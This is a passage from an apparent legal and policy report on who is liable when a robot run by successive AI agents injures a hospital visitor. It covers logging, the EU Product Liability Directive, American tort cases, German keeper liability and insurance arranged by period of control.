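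Makers worry that a detailed log could help a competitor, because paired records of what a policy saw and what it did are the usual material for training another policy to imitate it. The Data Act lets a data holder insist on confidentiality measures and, in exceptional cases, refuse access if serious economic damage is highly likely. It also forbids users from developing a competing product with the data. Investigators rarely need a whole log, and a court could give an independent expert only the few relevant seconds. A hash of the weights reveals nothing useful about how a policy works, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the manifest.

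Operators fear that a log will be used against them. A remote worker may expect her employer to study every hesitation, and a hospital may expect to lose a lawsuit because of its records. Aviation addresses a similar fear by separating safety investigations from blame, and the Machinery Regulation's limit on use has some of the same effect. But an airline passenger's family gets a public report, while the hospital visitor might get nothing. A fairer rule would ban using logs for routine performance reviews but allow using them after an injury. The log may also clear the operator, who would otherwise have to rely on a booking sheet.

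Encryption could enforce such limits. The robot would encrypt its log so that opening it required an independent investigator's key and a second key held by either the hospital or the maker. The hospital and the maker shouldn't be able to open the log together without the investigator, since the visitor may sue both. A court would need the power to order the hospital or the maker to use its key.

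| Remedy | Whom it mainly protects | What investigators may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite video unless an event saves it | Bystanders | Images of an accident that the robot didn't notice |
| Seal the log with two keys | Bystanders, makers and operators | Time, or the whole log if someone loses a key |
| Record commands without video or sound | Bystanders | The images needed to run a policy again |

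The remedies work best together, with a different storage period for each kind of data. Video could be kept for only minutes unless an event triggered a save. Six months of commands, at the 1.8 GB a day calculated earlier, would take up about 330 GB. There is little reason to delete handover entries, since five years of them, at 1,000 bytes each and ten a day, would take up about 18 MB and contain no images of anyone. Lawmakers could therefore extend the five-year log for safety software to cover every change of agent, with almost no effect on storage or privacy.

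## Who is liable when the agent is known and when it is not

The visitor struck by the hospital robot could sue several companies, and her lawyer would probably sue more than one. A company can be liable because its carelessness caused the injury (fault liability) or, for certain kinds of harm, even if it was careful (strict liability).

| Possible defendant | In the hospital case | Usual basis for a claim |
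|---|---|---|
| Body maker | The company that built the robot and its safety software | Strict liability for a defective product |
| Model developer | The companies behind A, C and B's model | Strict liability in the EU, less settled in the US |
| Persona author | Whoever wrote B's instructions | Fault, and possibly strict liability |
| App store | The store that distributed C | Strict liability in limited cases |
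| Owner | The hospital, or a leasing company if the hospital rents the robot | Fault, such as poor maintenance |
| Operating business | The hospital | Fault, including that of its staff |
| Remote operator | The person at the controls and her employer | Her fault, for which her employer normally has to pay |

The agents aren't in the table, because software owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Attributing the blow to policy C is therefore only a step towards finding a person or company that has to answer for C. In 第一财经's *机器人出事故谁担责？* (2026), Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD explains that this step is difficult because several manufacturers and developers contribute to a robot's hardware and AI, whereas a conventional product often has one control system, which is fairly easy to check.

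### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer strictly liable if a defect in its product kills or injures someone. It covers products that first go on sale or into use in the EU after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). A 1985 directive still governs older products. Suppose the hospital robot went on sale in 2027.

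A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable uses of the product, its ability to learn after the sale, and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A company that sells a robot body for other companies' agents therefore has to allow for how those agents might affect the robot.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extend the rule to software accessed through the cloud and treat AI developers as manufacturers, so policy C and agent B's model are both covered. The recitals also mention "related services", without which a product couldn't perform one of its functions. One of their examples is a voice assistant that lets people control products by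 speaking, which is close to what B does at the front desk.

Two exclusions matter for robots. The first is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a university laboratory published C for free and the hospital downloaded it, the visitor would have no claim against the laboratory under the Directive. If a maker built the same software into a robot and sold the robot, the visitor could sue the maker.

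The Directive also excludes information, including the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software". It is unclear whether this exclusion protects the author of a persona, which can be little more than a page of text. The author of "take them by the arm and walk with them" could argue that the sentence is information. The visitor would reply that the robot acts on it like any other part of its program. The Directive gives her argument some support by treating files that control 3D printers and similar machines as products, but its definition covers only files for making physical objects.

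### Three ways to install policy C

Suppose C has a defect that makes it drive the robot forward even when the arm is stretched out and someone is standing in front. The robot maker's liability for that defect depends on whether C was within the "manufacturer's control". A maker controls a component if it installs or supplies the component itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so.

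| How C reached the robot | Within the maker's control? | Who is strictly liable for the defect in C |
|---|---|---|
| The maker installed it before the sale | Yes | The maker and C's developer |
| The hospital installed it from the maker's store, after the maker had approved it | Very probably | The maker and C's developer |
| The hospital loaded it against the maker's instructions | No | C's developer, and possibly the hospital |

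Approving a skill for a store is hard to distinguish from consenting to its supply. Consent is harder to establish when the store does not review skills. According to the recitals, a maker does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to prohibit a component. A maker with a store like Unitree's, where users can upload their own models, might rely on this. But a company that runs the store and supplies the app that installs the skill has done much more than make a connection possible.

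A store that belongs to another company may count as a distributor. The visitor can then ask it to name a liable company established in the EU, or the distributor that supplied it. If it can't do so within a month, the store itself becomes liable. When a physical product comes from outside the EU, the injured person can usually sue its importer or, failing that, a company that stored and dispatched it. A skill downloaded from a foreign developer has no storage and dispatch company and may have no separate importer, so the store's liability could matter a great deal.

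In the third version, C's developer is still liable, because C is a product in its own right. The hospital is liable for its own carelessness, and ignoring the maker's instructions would be good evidence of carelessness. It could also become strictly liable as a manufacturer if it "substantially modified" the robot and then put it into service. Under the recitals, a software change can be a substantial modification, and the modified product counts as going into service when the change takes effect.

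The threshold is high, however. Under the Directive, product safety law sets it, which for this robot means the Machinery Regulation. The maker must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A cleaning skill that stays within the maker's speed and force limits would probably not qualify, but switching off the force limit so that C can scrub harder might. Even then, the hospital could escape strict liability by proving that the defect lay in a part that its change didn't affect.

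The maker may have to pay in the third version too, because of its handover software. In the accident with the unfinished reach, that software let C start while the arm was still moving towards the shelf. A court could find that a robot designed for several agents should never allow this, whoever supplied them. The maker could answer that its instructions prohibited unapproved skills. But foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, and under the recitals a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

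### When the cause is unclear

The visitor has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If the maker controlled all the agents, she doesn't have to work out which one was at fault, because they are parts of one product. Once she has made her claim plausible, the Directive also lets the court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including new summaries that the defendant has to compile.

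This rule applies only to defendants in a product liability case, and the hospital may hold the robot's log without being a defendant. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

Five presumptions can also help her:

- If a defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- The court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of harm.
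- It also does so if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely.

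The recitals apply the presumption about safety rules to a product that lacks the logging equipment required by law. The Machinery Regulation will require a robot to log changes to its safety software, so the maker of a robot that couldn't do this would be at a disadvantage in court. But no EU rule requires a robot to log handovers, so a maker that leaves them out of the log faces no presumption for that reason.

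The last presumption is the most useful when nobody knows which agent moved the arm. Suppose that the evidence points to C with a probability of 40%, to B with 25%, to the remote operator with 25%, and to the built-in software with 10%. No single developer is the likely source of the movement. But if the maker authorised both agents, it answers for B, C and its own software, which together account for 75%. The control test thus lets the visitor win against the maker in a case where she might lose against every developer separately. (She would still need evidence of a defect, since a program can move an arm without being defective, and the Directive doesn't set a percentage for "likely".)

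Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, so good logs protect makers as well as victims. A maker with a reliable command log could show that the arm was carrying out the remote operator's command under lease 43. If she had simply steered badly, her mistake would not be a product defect, and the visitor would have to sue her employer for her fault.

### One payment, several companies

If more than one company is liable under the Directive, the visitor can collect the whole amount from any of them. Suppose her loss is €100,000, and C's defect and the remote operator's mistake together caused the blow. C's developer has to pay the full €100,000 if she sues it alone, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The developer can then try to recover part of the money under national law from the operator's employer, and from the robot's maker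 if the handover software was defective. If one of these companies is bankrupt, the others bear the loss instead of the visitor.

Attribution still matters at this second stage, when the companies argue over their shares of the liability. The Directive leaves the division to national courts, which will need more than a command log to decide it.

Small software companies can avoid the second stage. A maker that builds C into its robot can't recover from C's developer if the developer was a small enterprise when C went on sale and the maker waived the right in their contract. An EU small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and turnover or assets below a set limit. No contract can limit what either company owes the visitor. The rule may help startups sell to large makers, but a maker that signs such a waiver has to test the policy carefully, because it will pay for the developer's mistakes.

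She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. A long investigation into which agent was in control therefore doesn't necessarily use up her time. But her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, and some evidence, such as the safety software's decision data, may be gone after one year.

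### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each EU country must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, and seven had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

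Germany has since moved to modernise its product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote for 8 October in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The Bundestag passed the law that week, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition.

In a country that misses the deadline, the visitor normally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The courts there must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they can't create a whole set of presumptions. She might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

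The national laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith note that Finland and Sweden proposed easier wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. Finland also rejects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter for a policy whose dangerous behaviour appears only in rare situations. Denmark wants to keep its own rule, which would require distributors to prove that they did not make the product dangerous, so an app store could be in a weaker position there than in Germany.

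### American cases with an unknown wrongdoer

Injury law in the United States is mostly state law. An injured person must normally prove which defendant caused the harm, but courts have relaxed this requirement in a few unusual cases, including two from California in the 1940s.

Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendectomy with a pain near his right shoulder, and the muscles around it later wasted away. He couldn't say who had hurt him because he had been unconscious. In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), the California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the instruments that might have injured him, could be required to explain what they had done. At the second trial, those who had treated him testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge still found against them, and an appeal court upheld the result in 1949.

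The robot case has some of the same features. The visitor was conscious, but she could not see which program was commanding the arm, just as Ybarra could not see who was moving him. The possible defendants also hold the records. It makes good sense to require an explanation from the hospital, the robot's maker and the remote operator's company, because each took part in the handover and can check its own logs.

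It makes less sense for policy A's developer. Ybarra's doctors and nurses worked together and shared a duty to look after him, while A's developer may never have heard of this hospital. The developer may also have nothing to explain, since A's session had ended more than two hours before the blow. Courts in some other states have declined to go as far as Ybarra even for doctors. The case also depends on inferring that someone was careless, which is easier when a patient wakes from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder than when a new kind of machine has an accident.

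In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters fired shotguns at a quail in the direction of a third member of their party. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. The California Supreme Court held both men liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. Both had been careless, so the court thought it fairer for them to bear the uncertainty than for the injured man to go without compensation.

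Successive agents will rarely fit this rule, because it requires each defendant to have been careless. If B was idle while C swung the arm, B's developer did nothing comparable to firing a gun. The rule is also unnecessary in the version with the unfinished reach, because the operator and C both contributed and ordinary law can hold both sides liable. Summers would apply if B never disconnected properly, B and C both sent the arm a reckless command within the same fraction of a second, and the robot executed only one without recording which. If both developers had been careless, each would then have to prove that the robot executed the other's command.

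A later California case, Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), divided liability among drug companies according to their shares of the market. Hours of control may be a weaker basis for dividing liability for robot injuries, because the drug companies had all sold the same drug, while an hour of deliveries and an hour of remote control may carry very different risks. On the day of the accident, A ran the robot for five hours and the remote operator ran it for 20 minutes, so dividing liability by hours would make A's developer pay 15 times the remote operator's share, regardless of how risky each task was.

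### Borrowed workers and borrowed agents

An employer normally has to pay for injuries caused by its employee's carelessness. Under the borrowed-servant rule, a company that borrows the employee pays instead if it had the right to control the work that caused the injury. In Standard Oil v. Anderson (1909), a winch operator employed by Standard Oil lowered a load too early and injured a man who worked for a company loading a ship. That company's foreman gave the signals to raise and lower. The US Supreme Court decided that Standard Oil had to pay because the foreman told the operator only when to act, while Standard Oil still controlled how he did his job.

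This rule fits the remote operator well because she is a human employee. If the hospital tells her only which shelf to reach, her own company probably remains responsible. If a nurse beside the robot directs each movement, the hospital may have borrowed the operator and become responsible instead.

Responsibility for policy C is harder to assign. The hospital tells C when and where to clean, which resembles the foreman's signals and suggests that C's developer is responsible. But the developer can't give C new orders in the middle of a shift, whereas the hospital can stop it. The borrowed-servant rule also assigns responsibility for a worker's negligence, and in law a program can't be negligent. American agency law generally treats programs as tools of the people who use them. A court would therefore have to find a careless person, such as the engineer who released C without testing it near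 people, or the manager who scheduled it during visiting hours. The borrowed-servant cases can still help the court decide which of the two had more control over the dangerous detail.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't avoid these rules by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

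AB 316 would cover C's developer, a company that retrained C, and the hospital. C's developer could not argue in its defence that the policy had learned by itself to move forward. But AB 316 leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer could still argue that the operator had moved the arm, or that C was not running at 14:20:03. Good attribution would settle these arguments, but AB 316 has no rule for cases where that evidence is missing. The visitor would also have to establish a ground for liability, such as negligence. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product for strict liability.

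### Rental scooters and rental cars

Another approach is to make one easily identified person liable, regardless of who was in control. Germany has done this for cars for more than a century. Section 7 of its Road Traffic Act makes the vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries that arise from the vehicle's operation. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and has control over it. This is often but not always the owner.

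Courts apply the rule widely, according to notes from Universität Augsburg. It has covered a parked vehicle and even a bite from a dog that a car had hit. The keeper can escape liability for force majeure, which very rarely succeeds, or if someone used the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge or fault. For automated cars, the overview by Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the parliament's research service, starts from the same system of strict liability for the keeper, fault liability for the driver, and compulsory insurance.

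Until now the law has exempted vehicles that can't go faster than 20 km/h, which include electric scooters. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), a government bill, this became a problem because victims had to prove the rider's fault, even to claim from the scooter's insurer, and a scooter's insurance plate identifies its keeper but not its rider. Compulsory insurance was therefore of little use to someone hit by an unknown rider. It was harder still to prove who had left a scooter across a pavement, since a passer-by or a storm might have knocked it over.

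The Bundestag adopted the bill unchanged on 9 July 2026 (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr*, 2026). Hesse's *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* (2026) reports that it passed the Bundesrat on 25 September and takes effect at the start of the quarter after its publication. The keeper is liable even if the rider is known. Deutschlandfunk's *Strengere Haftungsregeln bei E-Scooter-Unfällen für Vermieterfirmen* (2026) describes the change more narrowly, as making rental companies pay when the rider can't be held to account.

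American federal law takes almost the opposite approach to rental cars. Some states, including New York, had made car owners pay for accidents caused by anyone driving with their permission. In 2005 Congress passed the Graves Amendment, which protects vehicle rental companies from liability based only on ownership. These companies are still liable for their own negligence, such as renting out a car with bad brakes, and states can still require insurance.

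Suppose a tourist rents a car, injures a pedestrian and leaves the country. In Germany, the pedestrian can claim from the rental company and its insurer without proving that anyone was careless. In New York, she would have to find the tourist or rely on whatever insurance covers the car, which the state requires to cover only $25,000 for injury to one person. The argument for the American rule is that the renter decides how to drive, and a rental company that has maintained its cars properly can do little about it.

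Neither law is likely to cover the hospital robot. The Graves Amendment applies to vehicles made mainly for public roads. German keeper liability has a speed exemption that would apply to the robot, and according to Augsburg's notes, the courts refused to apply keeper liability to a mowing machine working in a field. A robot wiping a table is more like that mower than like a car in traffic.

As models for a new law, though, they lead to very different results. The Graves Amendment works tolerably well because a rental contract names a human driver who can be sued. If a similar law protected a company that rents out robots, the visitor might have to look for the developer of an unidentified policy instead. The scooter law deals with a situation much closer to hers, in which the victim can't identify the short-term users who follow one another.

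### Should the operator pay first?

A keeper rule for robots would make the operating business pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The European Parliament proposed a similar rule in 2020. It would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, required them to carry insurance, and capped their liability at €2 million for death or injury. An operator that paid could then have recovered money from other operators according to how much control each had over the risk. The European Commission chose a weaker, fault-based proposal in 2022 and later withdrew it, so the EU has no general rule of this kind.

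Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible. If the insured person made prohibited changes to the car's software, the insurer can limit what it pays for that person's own injuries. It must still compensate other victims, but can recover the money from the insured person in some circumstances. A robot law could treat the use of an unapproved agent like a prohibited software change.

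The main advantage of making the hospital pay is that an injured visitor can get compensation without knowing which agent moved the arm, because she knows whose building she was in. In the Bundestag committee report on the scooter law, the Social Democrats make this argument for victims of riders who can't be traced. The German federal government adds that fleet operators receive most of the profit from rental scooters, and that if they also bear the cost of accidents, they will add scooters only where the benefit exceeds the expected harm. A hospital that pays for injuries would similarly have a reason to keep its robot out of the lobby during visiting hours.

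Companies object that strict liability punishes those who did nothing wrong. In *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2601190001*, an association of vehicle-sharing companies argues that the government's figures show more scooters, accidents and claims, but don't separate the keeper's contribution from the rider's. This is a fair criticism of the data. The German government (Bundesregierung) cites insurers' figures in which rented scooters made up about 20% of all scooters but caused about 40% of the damage to third parties, possibly because people ride rented scooters more often. The criticism is weaker when applied to the law, which is meant to compensate people even when nobody can establish the rider's contribution.

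Others fear that the operator would become a scapegoat. At the Wuzhen conference where Zhu spoke, the internet pioneer Nii Quaynor warned against pushing responsibility onto whoever is closest to the robot, 第一财经 reports. He wants responsibility clearly divided among developers, manufacturers, deployers and software suppliers.

The effect on developers can be expressed as a simple inequality. A developer that considers only its own costs will pay for a safety measure if:

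c < q × (p₁ − p₂) × L

Here c is the yearly cost of the measure per robot, p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of an injury without and with the measure, and L is the average cost of an injury. The last term, q, is the probability that the operator can attribute the injury to the developer and recover the money.

Suppose that extra testing of C costs €60 per robot and reduces the chance of an injury from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, and that an injury costs €100,000. The testing is worth doing because it prevents an average of €100 of harm for €60. If operators always recover their losses from C's developer, testing saves the developer €100, so it pays for the testing. If they recover only half the time, testing saves the developer €50, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't test. In this example, attribution has to succeed more than 60% of the time for the developer to gain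 from testing.

But this problem would exist even if the operator didn't have to pay first. If the visitor had to sue the developer herself, she too would have to trace the injury to the developer's agent, and she would have less access to the logs than the hospital. When attribution fails, the developer avoids liability under either rule, and the choice of rule decides only whether the visitor or the hospital bears the loss. Having to pay first also gives the hospital a strong reason to buy a robot that records every lease.

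The incentive could get worse if paying first replaced the visitor's rights under the Product Liability Directive, because the Directive's presumptions can require a developer to pay even when the proof is incomplete. The Directive offers a way to avoid this by letting anyone who takes over a victim's claim, by law or contract, bring it in the victim's place. A hospital's insurer that has paid the visitor could then use the same presumptions against C's developer.

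Insurers could also put pressure on developers without investigating each accident, by comparing robots that run C with robots that don't. At the injury rates above, though, 10,000 robots running the untested version for a year would be involved in about 20 injuries, and 10,000 running the tested one in about 10, a difference that could still be due to chance. For a skill that runs on only a few hundred robots, insurers would need to attribute accidents individually.

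Making the operator pay first therefore seems reasonable for injuries to bystanders, provided that the operator must carry insurance and can recover from developers afterwards. The law should also stop makers and developers from using standard contracts to take away the operator's right to recover, because the Directive's ban on such terms protects only the injured person, and an operator such as a hospital may have little power to negotiate.

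### Contracts and insurance for each period of control

Businesses already divide losses in this way when they hire a machine together with its operator. In Britain, under the standard conditions of the Construction Plant-hire Association, the driver of a hired crane is treated as the customer's worker, and the customer is responsible for claims from the crane's operation. A hospital and a remote operator's company could agree to similar terms.

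A contract clause that assigns liability doesn't necessarily bind the person who was hurt. In Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver under a contract that made him the customer's servant. The driver injured someone, and the House of Lords held the authority liable because it still controlled how he worked the crane. The contract could only affect how the two businesses divided the cost.

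Ride-hailing offers a working example of insurance that changes with the period. The same person drives the same car all day, but in California the required cover depends on the app:

| Period | Minimum liability cover for injuries |
|---|---|
| App off | The driver's ordinary car insurance |
| App on, waiting for a request | $50,000 per person and $100,000 per accident, plus a further layer of cover |
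| From accepting a request until the passenger leaves | $1 million |

Insurers can disagree about which period an accident fell into, so the law requires the ride-hailing company to give them the exact times the driver logged on and off.

A hospital could insure its robot by control lease, with the remote company's insurer covering lease 43 and the insurer of C's developer covering lease 44. But a rule based only on the current lease would make C's side pay for the whole accident involving the unfinished reach. The policies would therefore need a separate rule for the first few seconds after a handover. For example, each insurer could immediately pay half, and the two could adjust their shares after investigators read the command log.

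Insurers would also have to define what they are insuring. If C's policy named only manifest b83e, a small overnight update could leave the hospital uninsured and the visitor with no defendant able to pay. If the policy covered anything called C, the insurer would be covering versions it had never assessed. The insurer could instead agree to pay victims for injuries from any version, then recover the money from the developer or the hospital if that party had installed an update without telling it.
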